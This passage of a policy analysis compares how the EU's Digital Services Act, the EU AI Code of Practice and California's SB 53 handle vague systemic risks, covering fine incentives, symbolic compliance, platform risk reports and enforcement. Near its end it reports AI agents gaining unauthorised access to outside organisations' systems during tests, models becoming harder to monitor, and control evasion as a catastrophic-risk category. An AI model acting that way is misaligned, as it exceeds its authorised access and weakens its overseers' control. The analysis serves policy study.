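Here L′ is the extra cost to other people from that unit, and F′ is the increase in the chance of liability. In a hypothetical case, F is 40%, L is €50 million and L′ is €10 million. The company expects to escape 60% of the extra cost, or €6 million. If the extra unit raises the chance of liability by 5 percentage points, it adds €2.5 million in expected liability, which is less than €6 million, so the company takes too much risk. If it raises the chance by 20 points, it adds €10 million, and the company is too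 cautious.

The calculation is simpler when the fine doesn't depend on the amount of harm. The company then compares the cost of its effort with the fine multiplied by the reduction in the chance of paying it. Suppose that assessing one more risk costs €2 million and the possible fine is €300 million. The company will do the assessment if it cuts the chance of a fine by more than about 0.67 percentage points. A cut of 5 points would save €15 million on average, but a cut of 0.5 points would save only €1.5 million, less than the assessment costs.

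A fine gives a company a financial reason to assess a risk only if doing so lowers its chance of being fined. If that chance is 40% either way, the company saves nothing by assessing the risk, however large the fine. The regulator therefore has to be able to tell a good assessment from a bad one, which is hard when the harm has no agreed indicator.

The true cost may also be higher than €2 million, because the assessment might reveal a problem that the company then has to fix. If there is a 20% chance of finding a problem that costs €50 million to fix, the expected cost rises to €12 million and the break-even point rises to 4 points. But the example leaves out lawsuits, bad publicity and employees who want to know whether their model hurts people. Some companies will therefore do assessments even when the expected cost in this calculation exceeds the benefit.

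Uncertainty can also be expensive for companies that intend to comply. According to a 2017 summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Baker and Raskolnikov's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* found that legal uncertainty harms companies when larger deviations from the law are more likely to lead to enforcement. The paper itself argues that large companies will therefore accept less favourable rules as long as the rules are clear. This makes industry's complaints about nebulous risks somewhat more credible, although a company that just wanted fewer duties would make the same complaints. A later article, *Probabilistic Compliance*, concludes that companies tend to take more compliant positions when uncertainty is lower. If that holds for AI, a clearer Code could increase compliance even among companies that care only about profit.

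### Procedures that look like compliance

Lauren Edelman, an American scholar of law and organisations, studied how employers responded to the Civil Rights Act, which banned discrimination at work without clearly defining it. According to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, Edelman argued in 1992 that employers had to work out for themselves what the law required. Many created new offices and positions. If such a response survived legal challenges, other employers were likely to copy it.

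Companies can help decide what a vague law means. In 1999, Edelman and two co-authors studied internal grievance procedures, which employers used to protect themselves from liability whether or not the procedures reduced discrimination. Courts could then come to treat having a procedure as evidence of reasonable effort.

Researchers call this symbolic compliance. Krawiec makes a similar criticism of American law in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*. In several fields, the law reduces a company's liability if the company has an "effective" internal compliance structure, but Krawiec found little evidence that such structures reduce misconduct.

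Symbolic compliance can be sincere. A team that must assess harm to democratic processes by March can hold workshops, interview experts and write 40 pages, even if nobody on the team knows how to measure the harm. Edelman identified ambiguous terms, rules about procedures and weak enforcement as three features of law that encourage this response. The Code's search for risks outside the mandatory four clearly has the first two, because its categories are broad and it mostly requires the company to follow a process.

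Financial incentives have a similar effect. If a regulator checks that a document exists but can't judge its quality, a company that weighs only costs and likely fines will pay for the document and skip the research. For example, writing the document might cut the chance of a fine by 5 percentage points, and doing good research for it by only another 0.5.

### What large platforms reported

The EU's Digital Services Act, or DSA, offers the closest evidence on whether this happens. Its Article 34 applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. As *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) explains, these companies must assess four categories of systemic risk every year:

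- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights
- negative effects on elections, civic discourse and public security
- harms related to gender-based violence, public health and well-being

Article 35 requires companies to reduce the risks they find. They must also pay for independent audits, in which the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", according to the legal text in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023).

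The DSA's risk categories are about as broad as the Code's, but a platform can't drop a whole category by deciding that it isn't systemic, whereas an AI company can reject a candidate risk on that ground. If the wording of the duty determines how complete the assessments are, the DSA should produce more complete ones than the Code's open search.

Nineteen of the 25 designated services published their first risk assessments in late 2024, according to DSA Observatory's *DSA risk assessment reports*. The EU had not prescribed a method. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) reviewed the reports of eight platforms and found that each took its own approach, except Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns.

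TikTok's 2025 assessment shows how a company can use this freedom. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how TikTok dealt with "rabbit holes", in which its feed keeps recommending videos of the same kind. TikTok accepted that repeated viewing can harm people's well-being even if every video follows its rules. But it gave one set of ratings to a whole category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also included overuse, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rated the category's severity "medium-high", its probability "likely" and the risk remaining after safeguards "medium".

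As evidence for that last rating, TikTok cited its removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But its main safeguard against rabbit holes spaces out similar videos that break no rule, and TikTok didn't disclose how much repetition it tolerates. Isola points out that removal figures can't show whether someone still gets a fifth video on the same theme.

TikTok could have done better without solving the hard problem of measuring well-being. For example, it could have reported how many users saw more than ten videos about sadness in an hour, with and without the safeguard. It would still have had to study whether this exposure made people unwell. But TikTok runs the feed, so it should be able to measure exposure. The vagueness of "well-being" doesn't explain why it left those figures out.

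### What independent reviews found

Other platforms had the same problem as TikTok. *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), by the civil society organisation ECNL, covers three rounds of reports on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. ECNL found that each report was more than 100 pages long, but none explained what level of risk was acceptable or gave the metrics behind each rating. X, for instance, sorted risks into three tiers without disclosing the criteria for any of them.

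YouTube wrote that it had reviewed its risks against every article of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but didn't publish the details. None of the assessments covered all the rights in the Charter. By the later rounds, every platform except YouTube had added a separate section on fundamental rights, yet ECNL saw no meaningful improvement in the assessments' content. This is close to what Edelman's work would predict, since readers can spot a new section more easily than better evidence.

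Some platforms published numbers, but these often supported less than the platforms claimed. X reported that users had appealed about 2% of the posts it labelled "restricted reach", and that it had overturned about 1% of the appealed labels. It concluded that the label was roughly 99% accurate. This calculation leaves out the 98% of labelled posts that nobody appealed, as well as posts that X should have labelled but didn't.

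ECNL also compared the assessments with the platforms' own transparency reports. In the first half of 2025, YouTube reversed 247,357 of the 483,750 moderation decisions that users complained about, or 51%. TikTok reinstated about 1.3 million items after just over 3 million complaints, while reporting that its automated moderation was more than 98% accurate. TikTok's accuracy and reinstatement figures can both be true, because people mostly complain about decisions they think are wrong. If TikTok had removed 100 million items with 98% accuracy, it would have made 2 million mistakes. Neither company seriously discussed the reversals in its risk assessment, even though wrongly removing lawful speech is a risk to a fundamental right.

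The reversals suggest that a platform may remove too many posts while doing too little to understand the risk, because removals are easy to count and to show to a regulator. CDT Europe had feared that vague duties in the AI Code would have this effect on speech. The figures don't prove that the DSA caused the mistaken removals, since platforms made such mistakes before it existed.

The DSA category most similar to the Code's "democratic processes" covers elections and public debate. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* (2026) rates how well platforms handled this category in the reports they published in November 2025. The two advocacy groups rated Meta "very weak" and Google and LinkedIn "weak" on whether an outsider could tell if the safeguards worked. They found that platforms mostly treated the risk as disinformation by "bad actors" around elections and rarely examined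 how their own recommendation systems might contribute. Meta's reports on Facebook and Instagram were almost identical, although the two services work differently.

In a sense, the platforms made a vague category workable by reducing it to the part they already knew how to handle. An AI company could do the same by assessing risks to "democratic processes" only by checking for false answers about voting dates. That would be a reasonable start, but it would leave out most of what people worry about.

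The independent audits had many of the same gaps. KGI, a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, found that the first assessments and audits did not properly examine the role of platform design and gave too little information about data, metrics and methods. A separate KGI commentary gives the example of children's compulsive use of YouTube. The assessment and the audit both mention tools that limit viewing time, but the assessment doesn't address whether these tools reduce the risk. An auditor can confirm in a few minutes that a time limit exists, but would need a study to find out whether it helps children.

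Kroet (2025) reported that a coalition including the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla reached a similar conclusion about the first round. Most of these reviewers campaign for stricter rules, so they aren't neutral. They also saw only the published versions, and a thin public report doesn't prove that a company did no serious work. Platforms must keep the supporting documents for at least three years, and the Commission can ask for them.

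The platforms can also fairly object that nobody had told them what a good assessment looked like. The Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, published an overview of the risks. According to Liberties and EPD, it explicitly gave no guidance on compliance and did not evaluate how well the safeguards worked. Companies could easily have read this as a sign that the regulators were in no hurry.

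### Whether the Commission enforced the duty

The European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million for transparency failures, according to Jahangir (2026), in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*. It issued its first fine for a bad risk assessment in May 2026, to Temu, a Chinese online marketplace. Temu had based its 2024 assessment on general information about e-commerce instead of evidence about its own service, according to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026).

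To check Temu's assessment, the Commission had an independent organisation buy products from the site. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or parts that could choke a child. The testers had selected particular types of product, so their results don't show what share of all Temu's goods is illegal. But the Commission concluded from these results and customs data that Temu had seriously underestimated the risk. It fined Temu for the faulty assessment itself, which it called "a particularly serious infringement".

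In July 2026, the Commission fined another marketplace, AliExpress, for assessing the risk of illegal products badly and failing to reduce it (European Commission, *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). AliExpress had used a metric, but only one, and it covered just part of the company's moderation and gave no reliable overall picture (Ernicke, *Digital Services Act*). AliExpress called the decision disproportionate (Jahangir, *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*, 2026).

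The Commission has also made preliminary findings about several other assessments. Companies can still contest these findings, which may not lead to fines. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026) describes one about children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram, in which the Commission called Meta's assessment "incomplete and arbitrary". *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* (European Commission) describes another, about rabbit holes and mental health. A third, about fraudulent advertising, followed on 3 December (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

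| Harm | Company | Evidence that could test the assessment | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal products | Temu, AliExpress | Buy the products and test them | Fines |
| Scam advertisements | Meta | Count the advertisements and user complaints | Preliminary finding |
| Children under 13 on the service | Meta | Compare the company's estimate with outside studies | Preliminary finding |
| Mental health | TikTok | Count similar videos in a feed, then study the effect on users | Preliminary finding |

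Both fines for bad assessments involve harms that an inspector can check in a laboratory. They show that the Commission can enforce a duty to assess risk without an official method, because it can compare the company's conclusion with evidence of its own. They don't yet show that it can do this for well-being, and none of the DSA's first three fines was about harm to civic discourse. The final decision on TikTok's feed will be a much better test for vague harms.

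Before May 2026, a platform could reasonably have thought that a better assessment would hardly affect its chance of a fine, but there are now two cases in which the regulator studied an assessment's content and rejected it. However, Eunews (2026) reports that the AliExpress fine was less than 1% of the turnover of its parent company, Alibaba, and that the Commission treated the law's novelty as a mitigating circumstance. In the earlier example, if novelty reduced the expected fine from €300 million to €100 million, the assessment would have to cut the chance of a fine by 2 percentage points to be worthwhile, up from 0.67.

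### Signing or refusing the AI Code

Unlike platforms, developers of general-purpose AI could choose whether to sign the Code. Meta refused in July 2025. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created "legal uncertainties" and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*).

Uncertainty is an odd reason for Meta not to sign the Code. The Act still applies to Meta, including its reference to "society as a whole", and a company outside the Code has fewer agreed steps to follow. Kaplan's other complaint, that the Code requires more than the Act, explains the decision better. If it does, a company could do less by following the Act alone and defending its own reading of it. Kaplan's statement didn't single out the list of risks, so it isn't good evidence that Meta refused to sign because of the list.

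xAI's decision suggests that the list was not the main obstacle for everyone. The company signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the open-ended search for risks, and left out the chapters on transparency and copyright. It therefore accepted the vaguest part of the Code and refused two parts with more concrete duties. It may have objected to the cost or principle of those duties, or expected the open-ended search to cost little in practice.

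OpenAI said before the Code was ready that it would sign. In July 2026, it wrote that it had contributed to the Code and endorsed it, and that the Code built on work the company had already done. For a developer in that position, signing requires less extra work and makes its relationship with the regulator more predictable. Comparing signatories with companies that refused would therefore exaggerate the Code's effect, because the signatories may already have been doing more before they signed.

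### What changed after the Code

Brundage and Ball pointed out in 2024 that the leading Western developers already tested for cyber and CBRN risks under voluntary commitments. A company that covers those two risks today may therefore be continuing an old practice. OpenAI's framework for the Code likewise builds on internal rules from 2023. Much of the visible change at OpenAI is in documentation, which still helps regulators compare companies.

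Harmful manipulation is a better test of the Code's influence because developers had not settled on how to treat it. OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, but dropped that category in April 2025 and left the problem to other policies. In 2026, it included harmful manipulation in its framework for the Code. Google DeepMind added the risk to its own safety framework in September 2025, the month after the EU duties began to apply.

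The timing suggests that the mandatory list influenced both companies, but doesn't prove it. Google DeepMind was doing its own research on manipulation, which later produced the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, so it might have added the risk anyway.

There is less evidence that the open-ended search had a similar effect. OpenAI's public framework leaves out public mental health, for example, although the company had already published figures on distress and attachment among ChatGPT users. A company can thus work on a harm that its framework leaves out, and publicity, lawsuits or concern for its users may prompt that work more than the Code does.

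The AI Office is better able to separate these causes because it can ask each company when a practice began. Suppose four of five signatories tested for cyber offence before August 2025 and all five do so now. The Code could have led at most one of them to start testing. The case for the Code's influence would be stronger if none had assessed emotional reliance before that date and three do so now, particularly if those three used the Code's procedure and started before any lawsuit or scandal.

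### Do open duties let practice improve?

Defenders of open-ended duties argue that fixed rules go out of date, while a general duty to assess risk can cover new problems and better methods. The DSA offers good examples. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that the Commission used the DSA in February 2026 to challenge infinite scrolling on TikTok. TikTok called the findings "categorically false". In its case on scam advertisements, the Commission faulted Meta for not properly assessing those that use AI to impersonate public figures. A fixed list of tactics from 2022, when the EU adopted the DSA, could easily have missed such advertisements.

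Companies can value this flexibility too. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that rules "must remain flexible enough to adapt" as the technology advances. This partly conflicts with industry's demand for clear and measurable risks, because a precise threshold is usually harder to keep up to date than a broad duty.

However, flexibility does not guarantee improvement, and the DSA reports improved slowly. ECNL found that the reports were better structured but that their content was no better, and Liberties and EPD described the second round as more consolidation than learning. The Commission found that the risk of scam advertisements "remained largely unchanged" over Meta's first four annual assessments. Meta had identified the risk each year, so the open-ended duty worked for finding it but apparently did little to reduce it.

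Hacker and colleagues think the DSA identifies systemic risks better than the AI Act does, but they cite a worry about "risk theatre", in which the duties create an appearance of control while the real extent of the risk stays uncertain. They also mention that computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists can each have good reasons for modelling the same risk in incompatible ways, and that neither companies nor regulators have a principled way to choose between the models. More experience may not resolve this, so companies left to themselves might keep using different methods for years.

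Enforcement has produced more specific commitments than the annual reports did. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026), the Commission accepted an action plan from Temu in October 2026. In the plan, Temu promised an analysis tailored to its own platform and "reliable metrics" to show whether its measures reduce the risk. Temu will also examine whether its recommendation system spreads illegal goods, and has four months to produce an interim assessment.

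The open duty let the Commission demand these details without a new law. But the plan was accepted almost two years after the Commission opened its case, and it covers one type of harm at one company. An AI developer can release several new models in that time. The argument for open duties is therefore much stronger if regulators quickly use what they learn from one case to publish expectations for all other companies, so that the next company doesn't have to guess what a reliable metric is.

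## What regulators can require and check

A regulator can spare companies some of this guesswork by specifying the details of a duty in advance. It also has to choose the kind of duty, since a law can require a company to pass a test, follow a process, publish information or pay for harm.

### Four kinds of duty

A legislator who wanted to reduce emotional reliance on chatbots could choose any of these:

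- A fixed test and threshold: the company may release a model only if the model suggests other help in, say, 95% of 1,000 set conversations about suicide.
- A documented process: the company must look for the risk, assess it, respond to it and keep records, but it chooses the methods.
- Disclosure: the company must publish specified figures, such as the share of users who talk to the chatbot for more than three hours a day.
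- Liability for results: the company must pay for harm that its chatbot causes, and decides for itself how to prevent it.

A fixed test is the easiest of these to enforce, but a company could train its model to pass those 1,000 conversations without making it safer in others. Disclosure is useful only if readers can interpret the figures, and figures on long hours of use don't show how many people were harmed.

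Liability gives a company a reason to look for risks that legislators missed. But a court would have to establish what caused a particular user's depression, for example, and a small company might be unable to pay damages. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, thinks the EU has neglected AI liability, and that other members have proposed adding liability to the AI Act.

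Cary Coglianese and David Lazer called the second option "management-based regulation" in a 2003 article of that name. Food safety law, for example, requires a food producer to work out where contamination could occur in its own factory and plan how to control it. Coglianese and Lazer argued that this approach suits industries in which companies differ too much for one prescribed solution and the regulator can't easily measure results. Both conditions hold for most of the harms in the Code's appendix, which helps explain why the Code relies mainly on process. The approach's main weakness is that a regulator that can't measure results has to judge the plan, and a thorough plan may not reduce any harm.

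### When to settle the details

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow compared the costs of deciding a law's details before and after people act. A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes the details beforehand. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, leaves some of them for a court or regulator to decide afterwards. Rules cost more to write but less each time someone has to interpret them, so they are usually the better choice for situations that come up often and resemble each other.

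In a hypothetical example, an official test for some risk costs €20 million to develop and saves companies and the AI Office a combined €500,000 each time they use it instead of arguing about methods. The test pays for itself after 40 uses. Ten companies that each release four major models a year would reach that number in one year. If the test were needed only twice a year, it would take 20 years, and the test would be out of date long before then.

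Cyber offence is a concern with every major model, but a particular test for it may stay useful for only a few months. One OpenAI model failed the AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range completely, and a later one solved it. A regulator might do better to specify how evaluators choose and replace their tests than to write one test into law.

Waiting has an advantage for public mental health, because better evidence arrives after release. The AI Office could then judge the company on what it knew, or could reasonably have found out, at each stage. Its early decisions would also make the standard more definite, since other companies could treat them as rules.

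Waiting helps much less with concentration of power. Kaplow's comparison assumes that someone can eventually fill in the details at a reasonable cost. If assessors disagree about what the harm is, a regulator will face the same disagreement five years after release, and will have to settle it while deciding whether to punish a company.

### California's narrow definition

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53, became law in September 2025. Its most extensive duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and earned over $500 million in the previous year, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

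The law deals only with "catastrophic risk". According to the text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the risk must be foreseeable and material, and the model must contribute materially to one of two outcomes: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage above $1 billion. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
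- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Two assessors would usually agree on whether a past event met this definition. But the definition leaves out a lot, including bias, misinformation and privacy, which Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) contrasts with the law's focus. It also leaves out 200 chatbot-related deaths in separate incidents. The criminal group that attacks hospitals might fall outside it too if the group directs the model closely at every stage, because that is human oversight, even though the patients would be in the same danger.

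A large developer must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risk, including its capability thresholds, and must then follow that framework. The developer sets the thresholds itself, so the narrow definition doesn't determine how careful it has to be.

Some breaches would be easy to prove. CalMatters (2025) reports that companies must notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they believe there is an imminent threat of death or injury. A prosecutor would need to show when the company learned of the incident and when it sent the report. A broken promise in the framework can be almost as easy to prove if the promise was specific. If a company promised 20 days of testing and its records show eight, the state doesn't have to estimate the risk, whereas a promise of "appropriate" testing would leave it arguing about what was appropriate.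 Developers therefore have some reason to make vague promises, though customers and journalists can read the framework and complain.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. A developer that considered only a single fine would never find a $2 million assessment worthwhile, even if it removed all chance of being caught. The prospect of several violations, or of bad publicity from one, could make the assessment worthwhile.

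SB 53 is clearer than EU law about models that a company uses only internally. According to Mayer Brown (2025), large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The law also avoids punishing companies for rigorous testing. METR's *Frontier AI regulations* explains that deceptive behaviour by a model doesn't count as a reportable incident if it occurs in a test designed to elicit it.

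### The EU's broad duty

The AI Act can cover gradual harm and harm to rights, which SB 53 leaves out. When enforcement began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentioned "threats to fundamental rights" alongside the Code's four specified risks. This suggests that the Commission sees the duty as extending beyond those four, though the announcement isn't a legal interpretation.

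The two laws differ mainly in the harms they cover and in how far a regulator can look inside a company:

| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind | Large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, rights or society |
| Who sets the limits | The developer | The provider |
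| Main evidence for the regulator | Published framework, incident reports and summaries of internal risk | Internal documents and the regulator's own tests |
| Clearest breach | A late report or a broken promise | A missing assessment or a misleading answer |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's duty sets no level at which a social harm becomes unacceptable and provides no agreed way to measure most social harms, so a bad assessment is hard to punish. *Article 101* lets the European Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act. Because the Code is not part of the Act, the Commission would have to show that a signatory failed to do something in the Code, such as search for risks outside the mandatory four, and then that this failure also breached the company's duty under Article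 55 to assess systemic risks.

The Commission could point to tests for cyber offence that every comparable company runs. For democratic processes, it would have to show that a competent company would have identified a systemic risk. Since competent companies may disagree about that, the Commission's best case would be against a company that hadn't looked for such risks at all.

### The AI Office's tools

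Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to use a series of increasingly forceful tools.

Regulators usually start by requesting documents or information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that companies must answer, and that if one doesn't, the European Commission can send a further request and then fine it for failing to respond.

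If the documents aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which has applied since August, lets it ask for the model's weights (the numbers set during training), the source code and the systems that run the model, up to the level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logs that would show what the evaluators were testing. Before appointing an expert, the Commission has to consider any contracts the expert had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

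If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the AI Office can ask the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient at first sight.

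Fines are the last resort. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

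These powers are strong for questions about the model, but few people are available to use them. Before the powers took effect, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave a slightly lower figure for the unit that does evaluations. If ten companies each sent four Model Reports a year, a unit of 40 would have one person per report, even if its staff did nothing else. The AI Security Institute needed five months to build a single cyber range.

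Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. These backgrounds suit the specified risks better than risks to public mental health or democratic processes. The AI Office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and hire others, so it could fill some of these gaps.

Responsibility for products is also divided. Under the rules on transparency and prohibited practices, for example, the AI Office supervises an app if one company makes both the app and its underlying model. National authorities supervise most other apps. If a start-up builds a companion app on a large developer's model, a national authority may have to examine the app while the AI Office examines the model, and neither may see the whole problem. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents make such divisions harder to manage, which could delay intervention.

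### The first requests and investigations

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

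None of the safety topics Virkkunen described was a specific social harm. A company's answer to the question about monitoring might still provide useful evidence on emotional reliance, for instance if it showed that the company checks for hacking but not for distress.

The AI Office then turned to two sets of incidents from the summer, in which an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked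 about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

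The companies have a serious legal defence, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release and both sets of incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. Article 55 partly supports this view, because it covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as its release and use. The choice between these readings matters a great deal for dangerous models that a company never sells.

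However, the cases would reveal little about vague risks, because agents that hack outside organisations raise questions of cyber offence and loss of control, which are both on the mandatory list. The main dispute is about when the duty to assess begins and has little to do with how broad that duty is.

### What the AI Office can check about a vague risk

For a vague risk, the AI Office can still check how a company reached its conclusion. If the company with 50 million chatbot users decided that emotional reliance was not a systemic risk, the AI Office could ask for four things:

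- The search: a dated list of the harms the company considered. If public mental health is missing, the company has skipped one of the Code's own examples.
- The evidence: the studies, incidents and usage data that the company looked at. Officials can compare these with public research and with complaints they have received.
- The exclusion: which essential characteristic the company thinks is missing, and why.
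- The follow-up: what the company did when new data pointed the other way, for instance if the share of users who talk to the chatbot for more than three hours a day rose from 1% to 3% after release.

All four checks work without an agreed measure of harm. They could catch a company that copied last year's assessment, or one that cited three reassuring studies and ignored ten worrying ones. Officials could also ask the company to identify a decision that its assessment changed. A company that has assessed 20 models without changing anything may have very safe models, but it should be able to explain why no changes were needed.

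Misleading answers may be the easiest breach to prove. The Commission can fine a company for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. For example, if the AI Office asked a company for all its research on distress among users, and the company left out an internal study that found rising distress among heavy users, the Commission wouldn't have to prove that the chatbot caused the distress. The AI Office has a confidential whistleblower tool, which makes it more likely to hear about such a study.

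These checks can't show whether a company's conclusion was right when the harm has no agreed indicator. Two companies might keep complete records on concentration of power, consider the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. The AI Office could reject an argument that contradicts itself or depends on false claims. But it couldn't determine which company was right by examining the model's weights, because the answer depends on markets, politics and what people mean by too much power. In the Temu case under the Digital Services Act, officials were able to have the products tested, but no comparable test exists for concentration of power.

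The AI Office can't check a company's conclusion about public mental health on the day of release, but it could do so a year later if someone has collected the right data. It would therefore help if the Office asked the company in advance which data would show that the conclusion was wrong, and required the company to keep those data.

Checking records also favours companies that are good at keeping them. A careful company with untidy files could be judged more harshly than a careless one with a large compliance department. Interviewing the staff who did the assessment would help correct this, but it takes more of the AI Office's time than reading a document.

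### Proposals to narrow the gap

Some recent proposals would make parts of the process more definite. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets Commitment 8 of the Code, which covers who at a company is responsible for systemic risk. The company has to assign responsibility for overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the work is adequate. The report includes a detailed checklist for this.

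Assigning responsibility could make negligence easier to prove, because the AI Office would know whose job it was to act on a warning. But a company can fill all four roles without knowing how to measure harm to democratic processes. Krawiec's doubts about internal compliance structures apply here too.

GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* provides a similar checklist for the documents in which companies describe how their models should behave. One criterion is that a company should include the system prompts of all its own products that use the model. This would help outsiders notice a change like the one xAI blamed for Grok's behaviour in 2025. But the checklist can only show that the documents are complete, and the product they describe could still be harmful.

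The AI Office is also trying to improve outside evaluation. In July 2026 it and experts from 19 organisations discussed a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. Participants were generally positive but raised questions and concerns, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The office plans a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who would have employee-like access to a company's models, staff and documents over an extended period.

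An embedded evaluator could find out whether a company had ignored its own data on distress, which a one-week test of the model would miss. But the evaluator might become too close to the company, or hope to work there later. The AI Office recognises this problem, since the European Commission's *Call for participants* suggests discussing cooling-off periods and rotating evaluators. It also asks which risks embedded evaluation would suit. Concentration of power is probably not one of them, because most of the evidence lies outside the company.

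In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that more evaluators wouldn't settle disputes about values, because they would still use standards that the providers set. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life where a company must make a judgement that science can't settle. At each point, the company would record its choice and the principle behind it. The AI Office could then compare companies and ask those that made unusual choices to explain them.

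One example is OpenAI's decision to count GPT-6 Astra's refusals as successes in capability tests, on the assumption that the model could have done what it declined to do. If a model completes 60 of 100 hacking tasks, refuses 25 and fails 15, its success rate is 85% when refusals count as successes, 60% when they count as failures and 80% when the evaluator leaves them out. If a risk tier began at 70%, this choice could decide whether the model had reached it. OpenAI chose the cautious option and disclosed it, but Martino Lena points out that nothing in the company's report distinguishes it from a purely technical decision.

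Martino Lena's proposal would make such choices visible without requiring a particular answer. The main objection is that a company could openly record a bad choice and carry on. The AI Office would also have to predict where the important judgements occur, and companies might respond with standard phrases. The taxonomy still seems more useful for vague risks than better testing alone, because it would at least show whether two companies that disagree about a harm are using different evidence or different definitions.

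Uuk describes an open letter in which The Future Society and other organisations argue that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' self-declarations. They want the EU to develop the ability to check claims about computing power and evaluation results. This would help most where there is a result to check, so it would do little to verify a company's opinion about harm to society as a whole.

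### Matching the duty to the harm

A regulator could ask for different things depending on when useful evidence becomes available. The three groups of harms would then have different duties:

| Harms | Main duty | What the regulator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy, illegal or false content, and unequal treatment in paired tests | Tests before release, with a stated limit | Whether another evaluator gets the same result |
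| Public mental health, major accidents, critical infrastructure, economic security and the environment | Monitoring and access to data after release, with a level that triggers action | Whether the data are accurate and the company acted on them |
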